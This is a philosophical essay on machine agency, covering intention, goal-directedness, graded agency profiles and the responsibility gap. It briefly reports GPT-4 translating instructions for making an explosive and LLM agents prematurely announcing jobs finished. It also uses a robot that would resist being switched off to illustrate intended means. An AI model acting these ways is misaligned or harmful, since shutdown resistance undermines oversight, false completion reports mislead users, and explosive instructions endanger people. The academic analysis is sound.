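In a later variant of the experiment, rats could make two responses, each earning a different food. After eating their fill of one food, they made the response for that food less often. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when the value of its outcome changes, and habitual if it persists regardless.

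*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes the same test for agents built on language models. Experimenters would train the agent to earn an outcome, then either set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tell the agent that the outcome had become worthless. The paper also warns that simple tasks can be solved in many ways. For example, engineers could add a warning light that goes on whenever gearwheels are worthless, and train a model-free arm both with the light on and with it off. The arm would learn one value for pulling lever A with the light on and another with it off. It could then switch levers as soon as the light came on, without predicting what either lever releases. To rule this out, the experimenter has to devalue an outcome in a way the system has not met in training.

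### Is this acting for a reason?

Dung objects that Butlin has only described goal-directed control, which Dung counts as a high level of goal-directedness and not as acting for reasons. Part of an agent can calculate outcomes without that calculation being the agent's reason for anything. When a woman reaches for a cup, her motor system may predict the results of several movements, but she can't experience or reflect on these predictions. If every such calculation counted as a reason, too much behavior would count as intentional action.

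Dung holds that a reason must at least be one of the system's own beliefs, or something such a belief represents. He takes his conditions for belief from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. The system must be able to combine its information with other information and with different motivations. The information must have some structure, usually with elements that stand for objects and properties. The system must also sort new information and revise what it has in light of evidence. Dung adds that having a reason may require being able to represent it as a reason, reflect on it, and endorse or reject it.

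The demand for reflection is the weaker part of the objection. Davidson's man flips the switch because he wants light, usually without considering whether this is a good reason. He could perhaps reflect if someone asked him, but a small child who drags a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits may not be able to. Yet it is hard to deny that she has a reason for moving the chair. Dung claims only that beliefs and reflection are together sufficient for acting intentionally. He leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some other way, so he has not shown that Butlin's systems lack reasons of their own.

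The demand for belief is harder to meet, but Butlin can partly answer it with the devaluation test. The model-based arm stores what the levers release separately from what the parts are worth, and it can combine the same information with a new value, so the information has some of the independence from motivation that Newen and Starzak require. The arm also revises its table when a lever starts to jam. And because the calculation determines what the whole arm does next, it is not confined to a subsystem that serves a larger agent, as the woman's motor predictions are.

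However, the arm can use its information about gearwheels only to choose levers. It could not conclude that a jammed gearwheel might be blocking the chute, or that the factory will need more brackets. The more widely a system can use the same piece of information, the stronger the case that it has a belief, and R-Max's two tables allow very little of this wider use. Dung agrees that some existing or near-future model-based systems might meet the conditions for belief. If we drop the demand for reflection, Butlin's claim is plausible for systems with a rich model of the world, but premature for an arm that models only two levers.

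### Defining what a machine intends

We may also want to know which outcomes a machine was trying to bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

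The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂. Leaving out some conditions, it says that the agent intends an outcome O if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with O fixed as it would have been under π]

where E[U] is the expected utility. Before gearwheels lost their value, pulling lever A was worth 8 to the arm. Suppose it pulls lever B instead, but the gearwheel that lever A would have released arrives anyway. It can then expect 5.4 + 8, or 13.4. Since 8 is less than 13.4, the arm intended to get the gearwheel. Lever A also makes a loud click. If the click were guaranteed, lever B would still be worth only 5.4, so the arm did not intend the click.

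The definition thus separates aims from side effects, even foreseen ones. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Means also count as intended. If a robot must buy beans, run the machine and resist being switched off to fetch coffee, it intends all of these, since it would skip any step that was sure to happen anyway.

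Sometimes it takes several outcomes together to explain a choice. Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, and none of these reasons would have been enough by itself. Ward and colleagues therefore fix a set of outcomes together and require that no smaller set would be enough. Without this requirement, the newsletter the charity sends her could be included in the set and count as intended.

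This definition does not solve Davidson's problem of the climber. We can use it to work out what an agent intended by a decision only if we already know there was a decision, and it is unclear whether the loosening of the climber's hands was one.

It also refers to the agent's beliefs and utilities, which we usually can't observe in a machine. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version, on which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains by it.

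They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One system had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. A second system, trained with coins in many places, took the coin and stopped heading for the end, so it had intended to get the coin. This is a problem for inferring a system's aims from its training, because the first system had also been rewarded for getting coins. Butlin can accept the result, since he says his account of goals concerns the standards that apply to a system, not what it has in mind.

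The behavioural version works less well for language models. In one test, a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, and it told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance sent, which is at least sensible. In another test, it translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the same definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Much more likely, the added sentence triggered the refusal by making the subject of the text easier to recognise. Telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed also changes the conversation in other ways.

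In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) develops a numerical alternative for systems that make decisions under uncertainty. He introduces measures of agency and an "intention quotient", which investigators could use after an accident to assess whether the system acted intentionally.

### Do language models use what they can do?

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. The measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues does not separate these. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to do so by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

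goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (possible with its abilities − random)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 centimetres on average, full use of its measuring skill would give 18, and it builds 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with little skill could still score 1 by making full use of the skill it has.

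Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on tasks with three to five simulated blocks. Each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful builder would take several and average them. The models measured a block many times when estimating its height was the whole task, but every model took significantly fewer measurements when this was only the first step in building a tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a worse tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not fully correct the problem.

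Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, and they ranked in much the same order across tasks. But the score measures only pursuit of the goal in the instructions. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early might be serving that aim well. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

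Behaviour alone does not show how a model represents its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moves through simple mazes towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. This looks rather like habit, and Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from texts about games to associate keys with progress.

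They then trained small additional networks, called probes, to recover a map of the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 to 76 per cent of the squares correctly. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available according to the recovered map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, about 58 per cent were right on that map. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have been sensible moves based on a false picture of the maze, as when someone walks to a shop without knowing it has closed.

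Another probe tested for plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly in only 7.3 per cent of cases, but the rate for guessing would be about 0.1 per cent. So the model's activity carries some information about moves several steps ahead.

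Yet this doesn't establish that the model uses a map or a plan in the way Butlin's argument requires. As with the units that encode a city's longitude, finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. When the researchers altered the activity in a single layer at the places in the text where the probes had found the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain other places in the text.

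Longer jobs also require persistence. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, gave LLM agents jobs that were finished only when an independent checker had confirmed a certain number of valid, distinct items. The agents often made sensible individual moves but submitted duplicates, lost track of their progress or announced too early that they had finished. In some settings, agents completed none of the jobs under a standard control program, but 25 to 50 per cent under one that kept a list of the outstanding work. On a different kind of job, collecting items, a program that kept track of progress raised the success rate to between 69 and 78 per cent and eliminated duplicates.

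In these successful runs, an ordinary program outside the language model kept track of what remained to be done. If persistence is part of pursuing a goal, the model and its control program together are a better candidate for an agent than the model alone. The same would be true of a ticket buyer that kept trying cinemas until it had found four seats, if the control program counted the seats.

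## Agency as a matter of degree

On most of the accounts so far, a machine either is an agent or isn't, which Longin thinks is a mistake. As he reads them, no artificial system is an agent on the narrow account and every one is on the broad account, so neither account distinguishes the docking vacuum from the humanoid.

### From two verdicts to a scale

Longin therefore proposes a scale with separate steps. The conditions of the broad account form the lowest step and those of the narrow account form the highest. Each step in between has its own set of conditions, which defines a different kind of agency. A system's place on the scale depends on the most demanding set it meets. Longin suggests looking for these conditions in how systems compute, learn and interact with their surroundings.

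People who study animals or collective action had already found the narrow account too strict and worked out kinds of agency to suit their subjects. Longin adds that the narrow account may not even fit human beings. Much of what we do each day is automatic, and we are inclined to say that children act even when they lack the mental states the account requires.

The objection about automatic behaviour has little force against Davidson, whose cook can add sage for a reason without thinking it through. The objection about children is stronger. Both halves of the main argument are also weaker than Longin allows. Davidson saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not act, and the conditions for minimal agency, as Barandiaran and colleagues wrote them, exclude most present machines. We could repair the second half by using Russell and Norvig's definition, which counts all four of our machines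 as agents.

A harder problem is that an account can put two very different things in the same category without being wrong. A mouse and an oak are equally alive, and biologists describe their differences in other terms. A defender of the narrow account can likewise say that the humanoid sees, plans and moves much better than the vacuum, but that neither acts. To answer this, Longin has to show that some differences between machines are differences in agency. He appeals to differences we perceive intuitively, such as the one between diagnostic software and Sophia, a robot with a human face. But people attribute minds to robots partly because of how they look, and Dung sets such attributions aside for that reason. Longin needs a capacity related to acting, and he looks for one in research on children and animals.

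### Keeping track of what others believe

A woman puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, her brother moves them to a coat pocket. Psychologists tell children stories like this and ask where she will look when she comes back. The right answer is the drawer, because she falsely believes the keys are still there.

Psychologists call the ability to understand other minds a theory of mind. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, asked what someone could represent that would let her track other people's beliefs, at least within limits, if she did not represent them as beliefs. Longin builds his middle step on their answer. He announces five principles and sets out four:

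1. We can link an observed movement to a goal it might serve, even if we don't understand the action.
2. Nobody can act on an object she has not encountered, and whether she encounters it depends on such things as distance, direction and light.
3. When she encounters an object she registers it at a place, and she can act on it successfully only if it is there.
4. She will act as if the object were where she last registered it.

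A child can predict that the woman will go to the drawer for her keys without having any idea of belief. The child can work this out from the fact that the woman last registered the keys in the drawer and has not encountered them in the coat. But a record of who registered what, and where, leaves out how people think of the object, so the child would go wrong in other cases. For example, the child could not represent the woman taking the keys in the drawer for her neighbour's.

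Longin thinks few machines reach this step. Engineers write most programs for a particular task, and learned systems extend patterns in their training data. Neither kind attributes goals to what it observes unless someone designs it to. BDI programs, such as the hospital cart's, come closest, because they record their relation to their surroundings and keep pursuing their goals. They can cooperate with other machines, but Longin says they do so only by observing their environment. If a second cart blocks the lift, the first records an obstacle and does not work out that the other cart is taking a sample to the laboratory. He thinks engineers would have to add a component that learns to attribute goals.

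It isn't clear why the cart would have to learn this, since a programmer could write a rule that any cart with a blue light is on its way to the laboratory. The cart would deliver its own samples in the same way with or without such a rule. Understanding others' goals helps a system cooperate or compete with them, but it isn't obviously necessary for acting. Frankfurt's spider presumably walks without tracking what anyone believes. Such understanding isn't enough for acting either, since a camera system over a playground could record where each child last saw the ball and display where each would look for it without acting.

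*The AI-Stance*, by Strasser and Wilby, helps to explain what has gone wrong by distinguishing two doubts about social agency. People who doubt that infants are full social agents do so because infants may not recognise minds in others, while people who doubt it of machines think that machines have no minds of their own. A minimal theory of mind helps only with the first doubt. Longin likes it because it explains behaviour without presupposing mental states, but the introduction to a *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* describes a narrower aim, which is to track beliefs without "representing propositional attitudes as such". A child who does this still has to represent the keys, the drawer and the woman's relation to them. Strasser and Wilby likewise describe these minimal approaches as relying on representations with content, whereas Longin hopes to use them as the basis for an intentionality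 without content.

Language models make the step look odder still. We can type the story about the keys into the model inside the ticket buyer and ask where the woman will look. Suppose the model answers correctly, and goes on doing so when we change the names, the hiding places and who was watching. On the face of it, it would then belong on Longin's middle step even without its loop and tools, when it can't so much as buy a ticket. If instead it fails whenever we reword the story, it drops off the step, yet it may buy tickets as well as before. (One could object that answering a story is poor evidence of tracking anyone, since the text already states who saw what.)

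Children raise the same difficulty. According to Butterfill and Apperly, in *Joint Action & the Emergence of Mindreading*, one-year-olds can predict what people with false beliefs will do, but three-year-olds systematically fail the standard tasks. The ability therefore appears before age two or after age three, depending on the test, and children reach for toys and push away food long before either age.

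Longin's wording sometimes suggests another reading of the principles, in which the system need only register objects for itself and act on what it has registered. Suppose the warehouse arm stores the position of each box and reaches for the stored position when someone covers its camera. It can then act on an outdated record, whereas the vacuum can only follow the signal it is receiving. This difference seems relevant to acting. But a programmer could easily write such a memory by hand, so the step would admit many more machines than Longin wants and would no longer have anything to do with understanding minds.

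### A profile instead of a scale

Even with a better middle step, a single scale implies that, of any two machines, one has more agency or both have the same amount. Dung avoids this by giving each system a profile, which is its position on each of five dimensions of agency.

| Dimension | Minimal level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | The system aims for certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance | It calculates the value of its possible actions from what they would lead to |
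| Autonomy | It starts its own behaviour | It also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in, and can develop new goals |
| Efficacy | It changes its surroundings itself, perhaps only virtual ones or under supervision | It achieves its goals in the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | It makes and carries out coherent plans over long periods |
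| Intentionality | It has beliefs that could serve as reasons | It can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

The lower level of intentionality is the least clearly defined, because Dung doubts that having beliefs is enough for acting on reasons of one's own. He uses "aims for" in Dennett's undemanding sense. Goal-directedness is the most basic dimension. A robot that chose its movements at random might start by itself and push furniture about, but Dung would not count this towards its agency. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another, and none of the five is defined in terms of consciousness. Dung leaves open whether a being could score the maximum on all five without experiencing anything.

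We can now score the four machines and a cat. We assume that the warehouse arm runs on stored action values and has frozen settings, that developers trained the ticket buyer on whole errands, and that nobody supervises any of the machines.

| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking vacuum | Minimal: finds the dock from many positions and corrects its course | Minimal: starts docking by itself but has learned nothing | High: reaches the dock without help | None: a programmer wrote in every useful step | None: has no beliefs |
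| Warehouse arm | Minimal: loads boxes from many positions, but without comparing outcomes | Slightly above minimal: starts when a box arrives and has learned its movements, but develops no new goals | High: moves boxes without help | Minimal: learned to grip because gripping makes loading possible | None: stored action values are not beliefs |
| Humanoid | At least minimal: continues until the task is done | None: waits for an instruction | High: moves things without help | Above minimal: puts several steps in order and tracks them | Uncertain: writes out its plan but may not reflect on it |
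| Ticket buyer | At least minimal: looks for a seat on different websites | None: waits for a request | Low: pays without help but acts only online | Above minimal: compares showings before it pays | Uncertain: states reasons but may not have acted on them |
| Cat | At least minimal: stalks birds in many settings and may compare outcomes | High: starts by itself and acquires new preferences | High: catches things without help | Minimal: Dung expects this of all mammals | Uncertain: may have beliefs but probably does not reflect on them |

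Surprisingly, the vacuum scores higher than the humanoid on autonomy, because Dung says that a system which needs a prompt does not start its own behaviour. The humanoid has learned far more than the vacuum, but learning only counts towards the high level once a system has reached the minimal one. Engineers could close this gap with a timer that sets the humanoid tidying at six every evening. Dung assumes that each dimension is unified, but this looks doubtful for autonomy, which combines starting by oneself and learning for oneself. These usually occur together in animals but often occur separately in machines.

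### Pairs that cannot be ranked

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the cat and the warehouse arm both rank above the vacuum. But the vacuum and the ticket buyer can't be ranked against each other, because the vacuum scores higher on autonomy and efficacy and the ticket buyer scores higher on planning. This holds even though we are unsure about the ticket buyer's reasons, since its score for intentionality doesn't affect its score for autonomy. The cat and the humanoid can't be ranked either, because the cat is more autonomous and the humanoid plans further ahead.

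The sum of the scores has no clear meaning, because the numbers only record an order within each dimension. Dung's account includes no rule for weighing planning against efficacy, and different weights can produce different rankings. Suppose we count 0 for none, 2 for high and 1 for anything in between, and give the ticket buyer 0 for intentionality. The vacuum then gets 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4 and the ticket buyer 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. If planning counts three times as much, the vacuum still has 4 but the ticket buyer has 5.

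This is a problem for Longin's scale, unless he makes its steps so broad that systems as different as the vacuum and the ticket buyer share a step. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, similarly criticize ranking machines by level of autonomy. A robot may work unaided in an orderly factory but not in a crowded street, or may find its own way to a destination that people choose.

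### Being able to do more

The objection that a machine can gain capacities without acting any more than before also applies to the efficacy dimension. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have diminished agency. This is plainly true in the sense that they can do much less. But a woman with this condition who spells out a sentence with her eyes is acting just as fully as someone who says it aloud.

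The objection is right about single actions, but we can still grade the capacity behind them, as we do with swimming. A beginner and a champion both swim, but the champion can swim further and in rougher water. Dung's profile similarly describes how much a system could do, how far ahead it could plan and how much help it would need, assuming it can act at all. Scoring well on efficacy and planning does not show that the humanoid's movements are actions, just as travelling a long way does not show that a boat swims.

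Strasser and Wilby argue that acting itself comes in degrees. They say a sharp division between creatures that act intentionally and creatures that merely behave would require a sudden leap in human evolution and another in every childhood, yet both changes seem to have been gradual. But gradual change can lead to a sharp one, as when water warms slowly until it boils. A child's abilities may likewise develop slowly, leaving a period when it is unclear whether she is acting, without making her later actions a matter of degree. The argument works better against Davidson, who holds that a creature with one belief must already have a great many.

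### Profiles made for regulators

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, draw up profiles to help regulators decide how closely to oversee a system. The profiles use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to affect the surroundings, and it depends partly on how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity rises from a single goal the system pursues directly to goals it has to break into many subgoals and balance against one another. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle.

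They score four systems, which are no longer new: AlphaGo, the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools, and Waymo's self-driving car.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Under Dung's rule for comparing systems, we can rank three of the six pairs in this table. Claude with tools ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. We can't rank Claude against the car, because the car is more autonomous and has more effect on its surroundings, while Claude can do more kinds of tasks. We also can't rank ChatGPT-3.5 against AlphaGo or the car.

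These profiles change with the equipment. Engineers can give a language model tools that let it affect more of the world, or a memory that lets it pursue longer-term goals, without altering the model itself. The ticket buyer's loop changes its profile in the same way, which is one reason to score the whole system and not just the model inside it.

The efficacy scores show how much the measure's purpose has shaped it. An agent with a limited effect on its surroundings scores 1 if the surroundings are simulated, 2 if people have to carry its outputs into the world, and 3 if the surroundings are physical. If engineers train the warehouse arm's network in a simulator and then connect it to a real arm, it sends the same commands as before, but its efficacy rises from 1 to 3. A regulator has good reason to care about this difference, because a real arm can injure someone. But a pilot practising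 in a flight simulator is acting just as much as she will in the air.

Generality is also a doubtful measure of agency. A pianist who can do little else is no less an agent than her friend who can also cook and repair cars. Generality does matter to someone who wants to know which jobs a machine could take over.

### Choosing the dimensions

Dung also uses "autonomy" and "efficacy" differently from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Dung says a plain chatbot lacks both, since it waits for a prompt and only people can act on what it writes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a score of 2 for each, because it composes its answers without step-by-step guidance and those answers can influence what people decide.

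Other proposals widen the choice. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, start from the conditions set by Floridi and Sanders and by Barandiaran and colleagues, and arrive at eight dimensions. They wanted the set to be intuitive and elegant, with as few dimensions as possible, and they admit that elegance is partly subjective. Wilson and colleagues go back to Davidson and propose three criteria. An action must be based on the agent's beliefs and desires, it must follow rationally from the agent's understanding of the world, and an observer must be able to explain it by tracing it to those internal states. If the last criterion means that people can do the tracing in practice, the hospital cart meets it better than the cat does, because an engineer can read the cart's stored beliefs and nobody can read the cat's.

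Wilson and colleagues also use a single measure, called empowerment, to separate zero, intermediate and high agency in a simulated maze. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it will observe next. It is 2 bits (log₂ 4) if four actions lead with certainty to four different observations, and 0 if all four lead to the same one. Empowerment is exact and easy to compare across systems, but it measures how much the agent could affect what it observes, not whether it is trying to achieve anything. For example, something pressing buttons on a remote control would score higher if more of the buttons worked, whether or not it had a goal.

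Dung anticipates the worry that his dimensions are merely a matter of convenience, and he leaves two interpretations open. On the first, his account is useful because it captures what agency really is. On the second, we should adopt it simply because it helps us compare humans, animals and machines, whether or not there is any independent fact about the nature of agency.

The second interpretation would not make the scores arbitrary. A coach and an insurer assessing someone's health choose different things to measure, each for practical reasons, but the person's blood pressure doesn't depend on that choice. Whether the arm has learned to grip in order to load is likewise a fact about the arm. But on this interpretation, we can no longer say that the profile as a whole measures agency. To say that, we need a reason for including each dimension that comes from what acting is. Butlin's account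 gives such a reason for planning, since it holds that a system acts only if it has learned what its outputs make possible. Goal-directedness also belongs, because without a goal nothing the system does can succeed or fail. It is much harder to find a reason for including efficacy in the physical world, and harder still for generality.

### Where the scale begins

Any scale of agency also needs a lowest point, or we will find a little agency in everything. Dung sets it at minimal goal-directedness, without which a system is not an agent. This excludes tables and pocket calculators, which don't seek out any particular state. But a thermostat keeps returning a room to the same temperature, so it may meet this standard. Dung could exclude it for Bennett's reason, that attributing a desire to it would explain nothing more, but he might then have to exclude the docking vacuum too.

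Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set the threshold much higher. They are replying to John Symons and Syed Abumusab, who argued that studying the dimensions and degrees of language models' agency is more realistic and fruitful than looking for necessary and sufficient conditions. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that the traditional conditions are unsuitable, because those conditions are modelled on human beings and so exclude most animals. But they think an agent still differs in kind from a system with some agent-like qualities, since we treat the two so differently. We rely on machines and keep safeguards in place, whereas we trust other people with responsibilities.

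This argument for a threshold is not very strong. Its example is a cat that likes to push things off tables, so its owners stop leaving mugs there. But people also adjust to a vacuum robot, by picking up cables before they start it. How we treat something depends on what we expect it to do, and that can vary by degrees.

The threshold itself is more interesting than the argument for it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil start from the notion that van Lier prefers to Floridi's, of an agent as something that things can be up to. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, for example, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent always depends on three factors, and what it does changes them in turn:

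- its accessible history, which is what this individual has learned and achieved;
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the set of ways it can interact with things, and which it can extend;
- its external environment.

An agent must also be able to develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned from others to crack things open for food may start trying to crack open whatever it finds.

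Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil test two systems built on language models against their definition of agency. Coscientist, a program that designs and runs chemical experiments, can search the web, read documentation, run code and operate laboratory equipment. It doesn't meet the definition because it can't add to these four abilities and its memory resets after each experiment. The second system is a simulated village whose characters each have a language model, a written identity and a growing record of what has happened to them, which they use to plan their day. When researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party, it invited nine others, and three of those invited more. Some characters who heard about the party changed their plans. The researchers who built the village claimed only that its characters were believable, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say these characters fit their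 definition inside the simulation. They suggest that a system with Coscientist's tools, memory like the villagers' and the ability to write new tools for itself should count as a potential agent in the real world.

By this test, the vacuum is not an agent, and neither is the frozen arm, which no longer learns from what it does. The ticket buyer isn't one either if it starts over with every request. Suppose, though, that its engineers let it keep notes and write its own tools. It records that a user always complains about the front row, writes a small program to check seating plans, and runs it before every later booking. It now has a history and a repertoire of its own. Whether it also has a new goal depends on what we count as one. It checks the seats only to satisfy the user, but the octopus in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's other animal example, which may start looking for fish to hunt with,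 does so only to catch prey. If such means count as new goals, the ticket buyer counts as an agent. If they don't, the octopus example doesn't support the definition.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's threshold also excludes single-celled organisms, which they think react as their kind does rather than as their individual past has taught them. Dung, like Barandiaran and colleagues, counts a bacterium as an agent. Dung still has a threshold but grades everything above it, so needing a threshold isn't enough to refute a graded account. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also allow that agents differ in what can be up to them, since bees can share far less of their history than people can. The two accounts differ in how much a system must be able to do before the grading starts.

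### Neither tools nor full partners

Strasser and Wilby consider how we should understand a machine when we act together with it. Philosophers who recognise only intentional action and mere behaviour have to describe every such case as tool use. Strasser and Wilby think this description no longer fits machines that learn and respond to social cues, but they do not consider these machines full partners either. They credit some of these machines with minimal agency and propose that we take an "AI-stance" towards them, between Dennett's design stance and his intentional stance.

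They argue that the design stance leaves out too much, because a machine's behavior within its own field may make sense in terms of beliefs and goals. But the intentional stance doesn't work for the machine outside that field, whereas we can keep taking it towards a person whatever she does next. For example, we can treat a chess computer as a player who wants to win, but that doesn't help us predict what it would do if the building caught fire.

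To take the AI-stance is to treat a machine as having full instrumental rationality but no reflective rationality. Instrumental rationality is skill in finding means to a fixed end, while reflective rationality is the ability to choose, compare and reconsider ends. Strasser and Wilby connect this distinction with Bratman's view that people who act together must both intend the end. Two cooks are not making a sauce together if one is helping only because someone is pointing a gun at her. Strasser and Wilby think a machine has no end of its own to contribute, but it may be so skilled at the means that the person can leave those entirely to it.

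This describes the warehouse arm well. It has no view on whether the boxes should be on the belt, and it may be better at getting them there than anyone who works beside it. The description fits the ticket buyer less well, on both means and ends. Language models do not always use their full abilities, as when they measured blocks too few times before building a tower, so treating them as fully rational about means will sometimes mislead us. Nor are they simply silent about ends. If the user asks for the late showing, the ticket buyer may point out that it ends after the last bus and ask whether she would rather go another day. It is weighing one thing she wants against another, which lies somewhere between finding a means and choosing an end. Strasser and Wilby could answer that both ends are still the user's. That is true, but a human assistant who raised the same point would also be thinking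 about the user's evening, and we would not call that assistant silent about ends.

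## Responsibility and moral standing

If a person chooses the ends and a machine only finds the means, it seems natural to hold the person responsible for the result. But suppose the warehouse arm finds a movement that nobody foresaw and breaks a worker's wrist. We would need further premises to conclude that the arm is to blame if it acted, or that its owners are to blame if it didn't.

### From acting to being responsible

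A moral agent is an agent whose conduct we can judge morally and whom we can hold responsible for it. Such an agent must be able to grasp moral reasons and act on them, which not everything that acts can do. A cat that kills a neighbour's canary has stalked it, and Anscombe would say that it meant to, but the cat cannot see that the neighbour's love for the canary counts against killing it.

Engineers could train the arm to avoid people by subtracting reward whenever it touches one. The arm would be safer, but a broken wrist would affect its training in the same way as a dropped box, by lowering the reward. The ticket-buying program is harder to judge. Suppose it declines to book a wheelchair space because someone else may need it, but books the space once it learns that the cinema releases unsold ones just before the film. Another person's need then seems to influence what it does. However,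 a habit picked up in training might produce the same behaviour, so we would have to test the program on cases unlike any it was trained on. Showing that it meets List's three conditions for free will would not help, since none of them mentions moral reasons.

A moral agent is not responsible for everything she brings about. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail may hit a cyclist through no fault of her own. A nurse may inject the wrong drug because someone else mislabelled it. Even if a robot is a moral agent, it is responsible for a harm only if it had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.

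Blame involves more than finding out who was responsible. When we blame someone, we resent what she did and expect her to explain herself or apologise, which makes sense only if she can understand the complaint. Gogoshin's *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* identifies two separate reasons why most philosophers think robots cannot be responsible: robots lack features such as consciousness, intentionality or empathy, and it seems senseless to hold them to account. Gogoshin thinks our actual practices of holding one another responsible require less than this.

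Something can also act without being responsible for what it does. A cat, for example, can kill a canary without being responsible for its death. Showing that robots cannot be responsible therefore does not show that they cannot act.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for some of the harms that learning machines cause. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. In his sense, a person has control only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely what to do, and have alternatives to choose from.

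With ordinary machines, this principle divides responsibility between the maker and the operator. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do in normal use, which gives her control over it. A candle has no manual, but everyone knows how candles behave. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is therefore responsible, although the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

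Sometimes nobody is responsible, even when the machine does not learn. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Her signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that in such cases we treat the loss as an accident and society bears the cost.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose a route. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no such command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on information it gathered on Mars. Matthias also imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping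 saves its battery and injures a child while running round the flat.

According to Matthias, programmers have lost control over their machines in stages. A programmer who writes a program line by line can find and correct any mistake in it. She cannot read what a neural network has learned, but she can still test it after training. If the network keeps learning in use, earlier tests may no longer apply, and because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. An agent may also operate where its maker cannot see it, so she learns of a fault too late to intervene. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. He calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks we cannot do without such machines, so our moral practices and laws will have to change.

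Although Matthias speaks of machine actions, his argument doesn't require the machine to be an agent. Even if the robot dog's gallop were mere behavior rather than action, its makers would be just as unable to predict it.

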